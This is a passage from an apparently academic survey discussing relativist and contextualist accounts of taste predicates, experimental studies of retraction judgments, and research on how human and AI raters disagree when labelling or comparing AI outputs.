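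MacFarlane replies that minimalism and relativism both oppose contextualism and objectivism. On both views, "This pâté is delicious" and "I like the taste of this pâté" can be right to assert in the same circumstances and still differ in when a speaker must retract them. But "delicious" and "tasty" occur in indefinitely many sentences, such as "If the licorice is tasty, he'll finish the bag". We need to know when people may assert or retract those too, and MacFarlane can derive this from a theory of the conditions under which sentences are true. He asks Wright for a different kind of theory from which it can also be derived. If Wright's theory had the same structure as his own, it would hardly matter whether its central notion was called "truth".

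This is a strong argument for having a systematic theory, but it doesn't fully answer Wright's challenge. He asked what in people's behaviour shows that they use a notion of truth relative to an assessor, and MacFarlane replies that such a notion lets theorists predict that behaviour more simply. That may be as much as any semantic theory can offer. But if two theories led to the same rules for every sentence, we couldn't tell from people's retractions which was right.

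MacFarlane also notices a problem with Wright's account of defeaters. If learning that nobody else likes the pâté is a reason to take back "It is delicious", it is presumably also a reason not to say so to begin with. Then "It is delicious" and "I like it" don't have the same assertion conditions after all. MacFarlane doesn't face this problem, because he doesn't think people with unusual tastes have to withdraw such claims.

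### Why take back a permitted assertion?

Ninan also questions whether the Retraction Rule makes sense as a rule for people to follow. We often retract things to avoid misleading people. A politician who accuses his opponent of voter fraud, and then learns that the accusation is false, should withdraw it because voters may still believe it. If I tell someone with a gluten allergy that a dessert contains no gluten, and then realise that I don't know this, I should retract the claim before she orders the dessert.

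Ninan argues that this reason is missing in the cases MacFarlane relies on. Suppose someone says that chili is tasty, and this is true by her tastes at the time. Her listener knows the rule for assertion, so he learns that chili suits her tastes then. If she later stops liking chili, what he learned is still true, because it was about her earlier tastes. So it is hard to see whom she protects by taking her words back.

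She may want to let him know that her tastes have changed, but she could do that without withdrawing anything, by saying "My tastes have changed, and chili isn't tasty". Ninan concludes that even if people do follow the Retraction Rule, we may have reason to abandon it.

A nonindexical contextualist can build on this objection by saying that Nora is now entitled to deny that licorice is tasty, and that she ought to make this clear to anyone who might buy her some because of what she said before. Her denial may then look like a retraction, although she only needs to correct a false impression of her present tastes. To answer him, MacFarlane needs cases in which people withdraw the old assertion and don't merely add a new one. He says that he would retract his own childhood remark about fish sticks, but other people might be content to say that they used to like them.

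MacFarlane defends assessment-sensitive language in general by arguing that a relativist practice would serve the purposes of our claims about taste, knowledge and possibility better than a contextualist one would. Ninan replies that MacFarlane says little about retraction in the part of the book where he develops this idea. A full defence would have to show what we gain by withdrawing an assertion that we were right to make.

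The Reflexive Truth Rule is enough to make the dispute faultless in the sense that Nora's and Leo's assertions are both permissible. MacFarlane needs the Retraction Rule to explain why it matters that an assertion is inaccurate by someone else's tastes, or by the speaker's own later tastes. If people felt no obligation to retract such assertions, his account of disagreement would differ little from the nonindexical contextualist's.

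It is also hard to find out whether people feel such an obligation. MacFarlane rejects the question "Were you wrong to assert that?" as a test because someone can retract an assertion without admitting she was at fault in making it. He also rejects "Was what you asserted false?" because a nonindexical contextualist could answer yes and still let the assertion stand. He prefers "Do you stand by your earlier assertion?", which experimenters can ask ordinary speakers, but he worries that someone who answers no may not be retracting anything.

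## Experiments on how ordinary speakers judge taste disputes

MacFarlane predicts that people whose tastes have changed will take back their earlier claims about a food. Raffman disagrees, and Dinges and Zakkou (2020), in *A Direction Effect on Taste Predicates*, quote her as having "no inclination to retract" in such a case. Two philosophers' reactions don't tell us how most English speakers use "tasty", so researchers have begun to describe such cases to large numbers of people and ask what they think.

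### Fish sticks, sandcastles and salmon

Kneer (2021), in *Predicates of personal taste*, turned MacFarlane's childhood example into a short story. John is five, loves fish sticks and tells his sister Sally that they are delicious. Twenty years later she asks whether he still likes them, and he says no. In one version Sally then says, "So what you said back when you were five was false." In the other she says that he is "required to take back" what he said. Each participant read one version and rated their agreement with Sally from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Kneer took relativism to predict an average rating above the midpoint of 4, and contextualism to predict one below it.

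He recruited 241 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the 164 who were native English speakers, passed an attention check and spent at least 15 seconds on the question. Agreement averaged 2.24 for the statement that John's claim was false and 2.77 for the statement that he had to take it back. Among participants who read a similar story, in which John used to say that building sandcastles was great fun, the averages were 2.21 and 2.34.

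A second experiment, with 87 participants after exclusions, used a more recent remark, in case people thought one made twenty years ago no longer mattered. Ben says at his birthday dinner that salmon is delicious and goes off it within a few weeks. The averages hardly changed, at 2.41 for "false" and 2.51 for "required to take back".

Kneer ran a third experiment, with 297 participants after exclusions, to find out whether people would ever agree with such statements. He compared people whose tastes had changed with people whose tastes had stayed the same. The table gives the average ratings across all three stories.

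| The speaker's tastes | "What you said was false" | "You are required to take it back" |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it then, likes it now | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Liked it then, dislikes it now | 1.72 | 2.05 |
| Disliked it then, dislikes it now | 5.96 | 4.25 |

In the last row, John says that fish sticks are delicious although he hates them. People called the claim false when it didn't match the speaker's tastes at the time he spoke, but not when it did, even if his tastes changed later. Contextualists expect this result. If people judged past remarks by the speaker's present tastes, as MacFarlane thinks, the results in the middle row should be similar to those in the last row.

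The participants disagreed somewhat, which the averages do not show. In the first experiment, the ratings for whether John had to take back his remark about fish sticks averaged 2.77, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.10. A spread that large is possible with that average only if some people chose ratings above the midpoint, so a minority agreed with Sally.

The results are easier to reconcile with other theories on which truth varies from person to person. Dinges and Zakkou point out that if truth is relative to a judge, as in Lasersohn's theory, it is hard to explain why anyone would say that their old claim "was" false. The past tense may mean that the claim is assessed relative to John at five, and relative to him at that age, fish sticks were delicious. On such a theory we should therefore expect low ratings for "false".

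### "Required", "appropriate" and "false"

In the bottom row, the speaker's claim was false from the start, and participants recognised this, but their average rating for "required to take it back" was close to the midpoint. Kneer also concludes that English speakers don't follow a retraction rule even for false claims.

But participants may have objected to the word "required", which is strong for a sister's remark about fish sticks. None of the three experiments included a plainly false factual claim, such as a child's remark that whales are fish, so they don't show how participants use the scale when a speaker clearly ought to correct himself. The difference between 2.05 and 4.25 is still informative, since participants saw much less reason to retract a claim that had once fitted the speaker's tastes than one that never had.

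Judgments about retraction depend on how the question is worded. In an earlier study by Knobe and Yalcin, Sally says that Joe might be in Boston, and then George gets an email from Joe saying that he is in Berkeley. Participants tended to disagree that what Sally said was false, but they agreed that it would be "appropriate" for her to take it back. Kneer (2022), in *Contextualism Versus Relativism*, repeated the study, asking about both "appropriate" and "required". Participants again found it appropriate for Sally to take back her remark, but they disagreed that she was required to. Something can be appropriate without being required, and MacFarlane's rule is that speakers must retract, so "required" is the right word for testing it, even if it sounds stiff.

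"False" can also mislead people. Dinges and Zakkou asked participants to imagine trying a new bubblegum called Yumble, disliking it and telling a friend, Paul, "Yumble isn't tasty". A few weeks later they have come to like it, and Paul reminds them of what they said. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to give each of two replies:

- "What I said was false. Yumble is tasty."
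- "What I said was true. Still, Yumble is tasty."

Other participants read a version in which they liked Yumble first and disliked it later. The average ratings for both replies were close to 50 in both versions, which favours neither relativism nor contextualism. People were slightly more inclined to call their old claim false if they had first disliked the gum. Dinges and Zakkou suggest that taste claims have both a relativist and a contextualist reading, and that a general preference for interpreting speakers negatively makes people choose the relativist reading more often when the speaker comes to like something they disliked. In all of Kneer's stories about changing tastes, as in MacFarlane's example, the speaker goes from liking something to disliking it. Kneer's results may therefore understate how often people would call an old claim false after a change in the other direction.

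Kneer thinks that participants gave these answers because the replies were badly worded. Neither reply seems like what most people would say to Paul. "What I said was true. Still, Yumble is tasty" sounds like a contradiction from someone who said that Yumble isn't tasty. And a person who says "What I said was false" may only mean that she no longer holds that view. She would probably rather say "I didn't like it then, but I do now", which wasn't an option.

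The 2022 chapter reports four new experiments with 724 participants in all. In three of them Kneer changed the wording of the replies, and the results supported contextualism. These results make it less likely that people are evenly divided about old taste claims, but they also confirm that people's answers depend on how the question is worded.

### Zeman on whose tastes participants use

In *Relativism and Retraction*, Zeman argues that relativism can survive these results if relativists make some concessions, such as no longer claiming that everyone whose tastes have changed must retract what they said before. People sometimes take back old remarks about food, and a theory must explain how they can, even if they are not required to. Zeman thinks that only relativism of MacFarlane's kind explains this well. If retraction is optional, Knobe and Yalcin's question about whether it is appropriate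 becomes relevant again.

Zeman supports this by claiming that in about half the cases where Knobe and Yalcin's participants found retraction appropriate, they also judged the original claim false. But according to Kneer, each participant in that study rated only one of the two statements. The averages come from different people, so they can't show how often one person gave both answers.

A better objection is that Kneer didn't check whose tastes participants were using to judge the claim. The story tells them John's tastes at both five and twenty-five. If they judge from the five-year-old's perspective, they will naturally say that his claim was true and that he need not retract it. Some relativists, including Beddor and Egan, already allow people to judge a remark from the original speaker's perspective when that is more relevant to the conversation. Zeman extends this to retraction. On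 his revised rule, a speaker must retract a claim if it is untrue as assessed now and he now judges it from a different perspective than he did before.

Oddly, the second condition means that Zeman's rule doesn't require John to take back "Fish sticks are delicious" if he hated fish sticks when he said it at five and still hates them. The claim was false when he made it, but his perspective hasn't changed. A relativist could add another rule for such cases, but she would then have one rule for people whose tastes have changed and another for people who misreported theirs.

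Kneer objects that flexible theories could fit any result, because if participants call the claim true, the relativist can always say that they were using the old tastes. Zeman replies that the purpose of the conversation determines when the original speaker's situation matters. In an example he borrows from Janice Dowell, someone buys a lottery ticket and says "I might win". The next day, after she has lost, a friend asks why she bought it. It would be strange for her to answer that what she said was false, because the friend wants to know her reason for buying the ticket, and that reason depends on what she knew at the time.

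This is plausible for the lottery, but it isn't obvious what Sally wants from John. An experimenter could tell participants in one version that Sally is deciding what to cook for John tonight, and in another that she is trying to understand why he ate so many fish sticks as a child. If Zeman is right, people should be more willing to call the old claim false in the first version. Kneer's data neither rule out nor support this kind of relativism.

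### Marques on the retraction rule

MacFarlane treats his rules as part of what makes an utterance an assertion. In *Retractions* (2018), Marques argues that no retraction rule has this role, partly because speakers don't seem to be obliged to retract in the cases that relativists describe. In an example of hers that Zeman discusses, someone says that he found the children's cartoon *Pocoyo* funny when he was three and no longer does, but that he wasn't wrong at the time. The speaker doesn't sound irrational or insincere. Zeman accepts this, so he gives up the general obligation to retract.

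Kneer adds evidence about assertion in general from a study of more than 1,000 people in the United States, Germany and Japan. Participants thought a speaker should make a claim he had good evidence for, even if it was false. Kneer argues that if we may assert false things on good evidence, it is unclear why claims about taste should be subject to MacFarlane's rules.

This is a reasonable objection to the rule that we may assert only what is true, but a weaker one to the rule about retraction. The traveller with the timetable had good grounds for her claim about the noon train, but once she hears that the train is cancelled, she has a good reason to withdraw it, especially if a companion is relying on it. We can expect people to retract a mistaken claim even if they had good grounds for making it.

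### Which theory the retraction results count against

Wyatt and Ulatowski, in *Taste predicates and retraction data*, accept Kneer's results but think that he and MacFarlane have misunderstood what relativism predicts. On their account, asserting something commits the speaker to giving reasons for it if asked, and retracting it cancels that commitment. The question is then what John committed himself to when he called fish sticks delicious at age five.

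Wyatt and Ulatowski conclude that a relativist should take speakers to be committed to defending a claim only by the tastes they have when they make it, not by any they have later. People know that their tastes will change. In one of Wyatt and Ulatowski's examples, twenty-year-old Paul says that McDonald's fries are disgusting because they are too salty. He knows that older people often have trouble tasting salt, so he probably won't be able to defend the claim by his own tastes when he is old, but it still seems fine for him to make it now. On this view, John at twenty-five can still defend his remark about fish sticks by the tastes he had when he made it, so he doesn't have to retract it.

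On this argument, relativism, expressivism and both kinds of contextualism predict low agreement with "required to take back". Only objectivism predicts high agreement, because an objectivist who comes to think fish sticks aren't delicious has to withdraw the claim that they are. Wyatt and Ulatowski conclude that Kneer's results count against objectivism and support the other four theories.

But these low ratings are weak evidence against objectivism. An objectivist participant who likes fish sticks will think that John was right at five and has since lost his good taste, so she will disagree with Sally too. The cases in Kneer's third experiment where the speaker never liked the food are harder for objectivists to explain. On their view, whether a food is delicious doesn't depend on John's tastes, so his claim should be as true when he hates fish sticks as when he loves them, but participants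 rated the two cases very differently. An objectivist could reply that John was lying when he praised food he hated, and that some people call a lie "false" because it is insincere.

Wyatt and Ulatowski's argument also creates a problem for relativists. MacFarlane used retraction to distinguish his theory from nonindexical contextualism, and they think retraction can't do this. They suggest asking instead whether a speaker whose tastes have changed could correctly say that his old claim was false. In their view, relativism predicts that people will say yes, and nonindexical contextualism that they will say no. Kneer asked nearly the same question about fish sticks, and most people said no. By Wyatt and Ulatowski's test, then, Kneer's ratings for "false" count against relativism, although his ratings for "required" don't. Wyatt and Ulatowski consider the evidence on this question mixed. MacFarlane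 would reject the test, because he thinks a nonindexical contextualist can also call the old claim false.

They also notice that their version of relativism allows John to say "What I said was false, but I don't need to take it back." This sounds strange to them, and they expect that most people would agree, which would be a problem for relativism. An experimenter could test this by asking participants whether John could say it.

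### Whether both people can be right

Kneer's stories are about one person at two times, but a faultless disagreement is between two people. A more direct method is to describe two people who disagree and ask whether one of them must be wrong or both could be right.

Wright acknowledges that some surveys don't fit his Folk View. Goodwin and Darley's findings concern morals, but Wyatt's 2018 paper reports findings about taste. If those findings are right, many people would say that when diners disagree about sushi, one of them is mistaken.

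Research on beauty seems to point the other way. *De gustibus est disputandum* (Bonard and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier studies found most people to be subjectivists about aesthetic judgement, although most people also distinguish good taste from bad. Bonard and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Americans about aesthetic taste. According to a comment by the philosopher Filippo Contesi, most participants accepted that taste can be good or bad and that people can improve it, but they split almost evenly between subjectivist and objectivist accounts of what taste is.

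It would be surprising if people were more objectivist about sushi than about paintings, and the apparent difference may be partly due to the surveys asking different things. Someone can think that a trained cook has better taste than she does, but that neither of them is mistaken when they disagree about sushi. She would look objectivist if asked "Is there such a thing as good taste?" and subjectivist if asked "Can both be right?"

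"Both can be right" is also ambiguous. A participant who chooses it may mean that sushi is delicious to one diner and not to the other, which would make her a contextualist about "delicious". She may mean that both diners are entitled to their opinions, which she could also say about two detectives with different evidence. Or she may think there is nothing to be right or wrong about, and choose "both" because "neither" isn't an option. Researchers could distinguish these meanings by asking whether the diners contradict each other, whether either has said something false, and whether either has made a mistake in forming an opinion. By Kölbel's definition, a participant believes in faultless disagreement only if she thinks that the diners contradict each other and that neither has made any mistake.

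Another limitation is the narrow range of participants. Kneer recruited all 747 people for the three experiments in his 2021 paper from Mechanical Turk, and he had to exclude 199 of them. Wyatt and Ulatowski add that his studies provide evidence only about English. Marques has tested Spanish speakers on words like "might" and obtained results similar to Kneer's, but taste words may work differently in other languages. Swedish speakers, who use *tycka* for opinions and *tro* for beliefs about facts, might give different answers depending on which verb the question contains.

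Surveys can provide good evidence about the rules of a language because, as Kneer points out, a linguistic rule, unlike a law, can't exist if nobody follows it. Surveys provide less direct evidence about whether anyone has made a mistake. If two diners gave different answers for 12 percent of the bill, at least one would be wrong even if most people said that both could be right. Taste is harder to separate from usage, because what people mean by "tasty" helps determine whether someone who calls a food tasty is right. But if Kneer's results show that "tasty" means tasty to the speaker, the two people who argue about sushi can both be right only because they aren't contradicting each other, so theirs isn't a faultless disagreement in Kölbel's sense.

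## What rating data show about error and variation in judging AI outputs

Kneer's participants judged a disagreement between other people, whereas raters who label texts or AI answers disagree with each other. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of these raters' verdicts. Developers usually treated the differences as noise and removed them by taking a majority vote. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), the computational linguist Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for differences that arise because a matter is subjective or more than one view is plausible, and argued that developers should keep them. Researchers have since tried to separate this variation from mistakes.

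### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items to which two raters give the same label. But two people who label at random will sometimes agree, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which we would expect them to agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance.

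Suppose two raters check the dates in 100 chatbot answers, with these results:

| | B says "correct" | B says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| A says "correct" | 32 | 18 |
| A says "incorrect" | 18 | 32 |

The two raters agree on 64 of the 100 answers, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.64. Each rater says "correct" half the time, so by chance they would both say "correct" on a quarter of the answers and both say "incorrect" on another quarter. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is then 0.5. Kappa is (0.64 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.28, which is low.

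Now suppose the same raters judge whether 100 jokes are funny, and the counts come out the same. Kappa is 0.28 again, because the formula uses only the counts. But each of the 36 disagreements about dates involves a mistake, while the 36 disagreements about jokes may involve none. So we can't tell from a low kappa whether anyone has made a mistake, and a high kappa doesn't rule out mistakes, since both raters may have accepted the same wrong date.

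Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If two raters disagree about 10 of 100 answers and each uses the two labels equally often, kappa is 0.8. If each rater instead labels 90 answers "correct", pₑ rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.44, although they still disagree about 10 answers.

Krippendorff's alpha is a similar statistic for larger groups of raters and for scales with several steps. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to say how similar two AI answers were. Alpha was lower for similarity of meaning (0.33) than for overall similarity (0.37), even though two raters were within one point of each other more often on meaning (81.5 percent of comparisons, compared with 78.1 percent).

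When raters judge recorded events, researchers can look for mistakes by checking the recording. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers labelled the same 32 recorded runs of AI agents working on software, noting for instance whether the agent had looked at the program's interface before editing the code. The researchers then rechecked 110 entries on which the reviewers differed and changed the main reviewer's label in 17 (15 percent). The other 93 differences weren't necessarily mistakes by the second reviewer. Many disagreements were about whether to mark something "not observed" or "unknown", which suggests that the categories were unclear. When raters disagree about whether a joke is funny, there is no recording to check, so researchers need other methods.

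### Checking explanations

In natural language inference, a rater reads a premise and a hypothesis and says whether the hypothesis follows from the premise ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four raters to label 500 such pairs and to write a sentence explaining each label. The raters could choose more than one label per pair, and they gave 1,933 explained labels in total. At least a month later, the same raters read all the explanations, including their own, without being told who wrote them, and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the raters who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

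In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might be priced as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two raters chose "neutral" because the premise gives no upper limit on the price. Another chose "contradiction" because the price in the text is 5 or 6 cents, not $5. That rater later rejected this explanation, although two of the other raters accepted it.

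When the raters checked their own explanations, they stood by 88.6 percent of them. If we count each label once per item, the 500 items had 878 labels before the check and 749 after it, so 129 labels, or 15 percent, were errors. We can measure disagreement by the number of labels beyond one per item. There were 378 of these before the check, and errors can account for at most 129 of them, or about a third. But if a label counts as valid only when most of the other raters accept an explanation for it, only 642 labels remain, and error could account for up to 62 percent of the extra labels. So the share of disagreement we attribute to error depends heavily on who decides what an error is. It also depends on the items, which the researchers drew from a collection of pairs that earlier raters had disagreed about.

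Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the raters checked their own explanations, and to 0.69 when labels that most of the other raters rejected were removed. Part of the second rise is automatic, because removing such labels increases agreement whether or not they were wrong.

The check also tests only whether a rater's reason fits her label, not whether the reason is true. Suppose a rater says that a chatbot is wrong to date the opening of the Berlin Wall to 1989, because she believes it opened in 1990, the year Germany was reunified. Her explanation fits her label, and she will probably still accept it next month, so the check would count her mistake as legitimate variation. The check can also err in the other direction, because a rater who reads three other people's explanations may be talked out of a defensible label.

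Explanations can also reveal differences between people who gave the same label. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) asked raters to explain their labels on 122 items and found that in about 13 percent of cases people chose the same label but understood the text differently. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), raters chose a single label in 83 percent of responses, which means that much of the variation came from differences between people rather than individual raters being undecided.

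### Error relative to the group and to oneself

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the VariErr labels with a model of why raters differ. An item may be hard, a rater may have stable habits such as strictness, and anyone may have a momentary lapse. Raters may also differ about what the right label is. The researchers write this as

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

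where μⱼ is the shared interpretation of item j, δᵢⱼ is rater i's stable departure from it, and μᵢⱼ is the label that rater i takes to be right. If δᵢⱼ is always zero, there is one right answer for everybody. If it isn't, each rater has what the researchers call an individual ground truth, which resembles a perspective in Kölbel's theory.

They compared two definitions of error. Under the first, a rater makes an error when she departs from the consensus. The odds of this were nine times as high for ambiguous items as for others. By the model's estimates, a typical rater departed from the consensus on about 6 percent of unambiguous items and 35 percent of ambiguous ones. Under the second definition, a rater makes an error when she later rejects her own explanation. Errors of this kind were less likely on ambiguous items.

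Chew and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement in this dataset is systematic human variation. The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they used the pattern of labels to decide which items were ambiguous, which made those items likely to show more departures from the consensus. How often raters rejected their own explanations depended mostly on the rater, and with only four raters, one unusually strict or lenient person could have a large effect. They describe their method as "evidence toward, not a proof of" legitimate variation, since raters may also agree because they share a bad habit.

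Two of their illustrations show why such data alone can't distinguish error from legitimate variation. In the first, one rater always accepts the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures, and another, lacking the medical knowledge, always rejects it. In the second, one rater always labels the remark "You're being ridiculous" offensive, and another never does. In both cases, two consistent raters always disagree, yet the researchers classify the first case as error and the second as a difference in interpretation. They can do this only because they already assume that the effects of vitamin D are the same whoever is judging, and that offensiveness depends partly on the judge. Wright devised cognitive command to justify assumptions of this kind.

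### Rating the same item twice

*Consistency is Key* (2023) reports that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a computational linguistics archive state how often raters agree with their own earlier labels. To measure this agreement, the researchers chose 50 items from each of four tasks, all of which had divided earlier raters. Sixteen people labelled the items twice, two weeks apart. The table gives the average agreement in percent.

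| Task | With other raters | With their own earlier labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3 | 74.4 |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6 | 69.2 |
| Does one statement follow from another? | 58.6 | 72.6 |
| Does an expression refer to anything? | 76.2 | 80.5 |
| All four tasks | 66.7 | 74.2 |

*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran 2023) reports similar results for hate speech. Twenty-two people labelled 96 texts as hateful or not, then labelled them again two to eight weeks later. They agreed with themselves 74.5 percent of the time and with each other 64.2 percent of the time, with an average kappa of 0.29 between raters. The most consistent person repeated 91.6 percent of their labels, and the least consistent repeated only 20 percent. Someone who guessed would repeat about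 half, so this person may have mixed up the two answers in one round.

In *Consistency is Key*, people disagreed with themselves about 26 percent of the time and with others about 33 percent of the time. If two people have exactly the same leanings, and each sometimes gives a different answer for no lasting reason, they will disagree with each other as often as each disagrees with herself. So this wavering alone could produce about three quarters of the disagreement between raters, and stable differences of opinion may explain much less of it than the raw disagreement suggests. This estimate is rough, since people who remember their first answers will seem more consistent than they are.

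A rater's inconsistency shows error in matters of fact, but not necessarily in matters of taste. A rater who calls a date correct and two weeks later calls it incorrect was wrong at least once, and we know this without looking up the date. A rater who finds a joke funny one week and not the next may have reported her reaction accurately both times. But under Wright's Stability defeater, her changing reaction means she isn't entitled to say that the joke *is* funny.

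The researchers tried to identify the cause of disagreement by measuring both agreement between raters and each rater's own consistency. If raters disagree with each other but are individually consistent, an item is probably subjective. If they are also individually inconsistent, it is probably ambiguous, difficult or badly labelled. About 14.5 percent of the items were in the first group and 36.5 percent in the second. To check this interpretation, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They found it hard to agree, with scores between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, and their classifications had no significant relationship to the measured agreement. The check therefore didn't support the idea that we can recognise subjective items by their pattern of agreement. The data also didn't confirm that judgements of offence and sentiment are more subjective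 than judgements about language.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters disagreed considerably with each other about similarity of meaning, but they were highly consistent when they saw the same pair of answers again in the opposite order. Raters may have differed consistently in what they took "similar in meaning" to require, in which case they were answering different questions.

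Two raters in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) rescored 250 texts. Their first scores had correlated weakly with each other, but their second scores correlated at 0.678, and each rater's second scores correlated more closely with the other's than with their own first scores. They may have come to understand the scale in the same way, in which case much of their original disagreement was about how to use it. But extreme differences also tend to shrink when people rate things again, which may explain why the scores changed most where the raters had been furthest apart.

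Repeat ratings are good for finding carelessness and unclear instructions, but they can't reveal a mistake that a rater makes every time, such as rejecting the claim about vitamin D.

### Why preferences split

The studies of repeated ratings mostly used short texts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied how people chose between two chatbot answers in two datasets. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four raters, and HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000, each judged by three to five. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers, unless everybody had at most a slight preference. By this measure, 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 diverged. Agreement between raters was low. Kappa, weighted to penalise large differences more heavily, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389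 for HelpSteer2.

The researchers studied 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to develop a list of causes for the divergence. Three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their agreement had a kappa of about 0.6. The table shows how often each cause occurred. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one pair can have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
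|---|---|---|
| The request was underspecified | 20% | 22% |
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing because of limited abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complied and the other refused | 5% | 4% |
| Both refused, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
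| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from raters' errors. The last row of the table covers pairs in which an answer contained a mistake, such as an invented fact, that some raters may have missed or considered less important than others did. A rater who missed an invented fact made an error, but one who noticed it and still preferred the answer because the rest was much more helpful may not have. The table doesn't separate these cases, so neither 14 nor 24 percent is an estimate of how often raters were wrong.

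Mistakes may also be hidden in the other rows. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers and didn't ask the raters for their reasons. If one rater preferred the shorter answer because she had skimmed the longer one and missed its best point, her disagreement would look like a difference of taste about length. We have some evidence that outsiders often misjudge such reasons. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* found low agreement (an alpha of 0.30) between the reasons ordinary raters gave for their labels and those linguists had assigned to the same kind of variation.

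Whether two raters contradict each other also depends on what they were asked. MultiPref asked raters which answer they preferred. If one person prefers the short answer and another prefers the long one, each may have reported her own preference correctly, and then they don't contradict each other. HelpSteer2 asked raters to score how helpful each answer was, which is closer to a claim about the answer, so two people who give it different scores might really disagree. But when a request is underspecified, they may be interpreting it differently. Given the HelpSteer2 prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one chatbot introduced itself as a database, while the other displayed a database prompt and waited for a command. Each answer suits a different reasonable interpretation of the request.

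### Countries, groups and experts

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked whether people with different values want different answers. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using samples that matched each country's population. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose their favourite of four answers to each. Three answers were written or selected to express different values, for instance traditional, secular or balanced between the two, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. In every country, people differed widely in the values they favoured.

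In one of the researchers' examples, a user says "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, and it is hard to see what mistake either group would be making. The study wasn't designed to find mistakes, and it doesn't measure how much of the disagreement is due to error. Some of the variation may also be noise, since even people who clicked at random on 20 requests would differ in their average scores. Repeating the questions would show how much of the difference is stable.

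The study also gives a reason to be careful about treating agreement between raters as evidence of shared values. The researchers tested 21 language models and found that their answers expressed much the same values. On average, only 15 percent of a model's sets of four answers included one that expressed traditional values. Raters who choose between answers that express similar values can't show that they disagree about those values, so they may seem to agree because nobody offered them the answer they wanted. The researchers therefore had a model write four deliberately different answers at once, and collected 233,319 comparisons this way from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, so the data show how a group divides over an item.

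Even if groups of raters differed greatly, we could not predict from this how a particular member would judge. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that differences in labels may come largely from how individuals respond to particular items, more than from raters' characteristics or the items alone. So knowing a rater's background may not be enough to tell whether an unusual label is a mistake.

Expertise seems a better guide, since an expert may know something that other raters don't. In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too, which avoids having to break ties. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6 percent of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent. Jha treats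 9.2 percent as a minimum because these are the easier pairs.

Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1 percent of pairs, so the crowdworkers were not necessarily wrong about these pairs. If experts could reliably tell which answer is better, we would expect them to agree more often. Experts may well be right when the dispute is about whether an answer contains a medical or legal mistake, but an expert who prefers a more technical explanation is not obviously correcting a beginner who prefers a simple one. Jha's figures don't separate these two kinds of dispute.

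The differences mostly cancelled out in averages. Jha ranked six models by how often they won, and the order was the same whether crowdworkers or experts picked the winners. This may have been partly luck. Jha estimates that changing the group of raters has a 28 percent chance of moving at least one model in a ranking of six, and an 86 percent chance in a ranking of ten. Anyone who trains a model on individual labels can't rely on the differences cancelling out.

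### Whether AI judges notice that an item is contested

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of people. When raters are split over two answers, an ideal AI judge would presumably call a tie or report the disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this with a widely used prompt that asks a language model which of two answers is better. In the MultiPref dataset, the judge picked a winner in 73.1 percent of the pairs on which people agreed and 73.8 percent of those on which they diverged. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6 and 57.3 percent. So the judge did little to separate contested pairs from uncontested ones. When people were split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the answer that complied 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent.

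An AI judge's confidence isn't a reliable warning of error either. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), language models compared pairs of search results in both orders. Some pairs ended in a tie because the model's preference changed with the order. In about 75 percent of these ties, the model's confidence was above 0.95 both times. Jha found that three open-weight models reversed their preference on 23.7 to 44.6 percent of pairs when the order changed. When only the answer format changed, one model gave the same judgment on just 47.2 percent of 500 pairs. These reversals are faults in the judge rather than differences between two points of view, since the order of two answers has no bearing on which is better.

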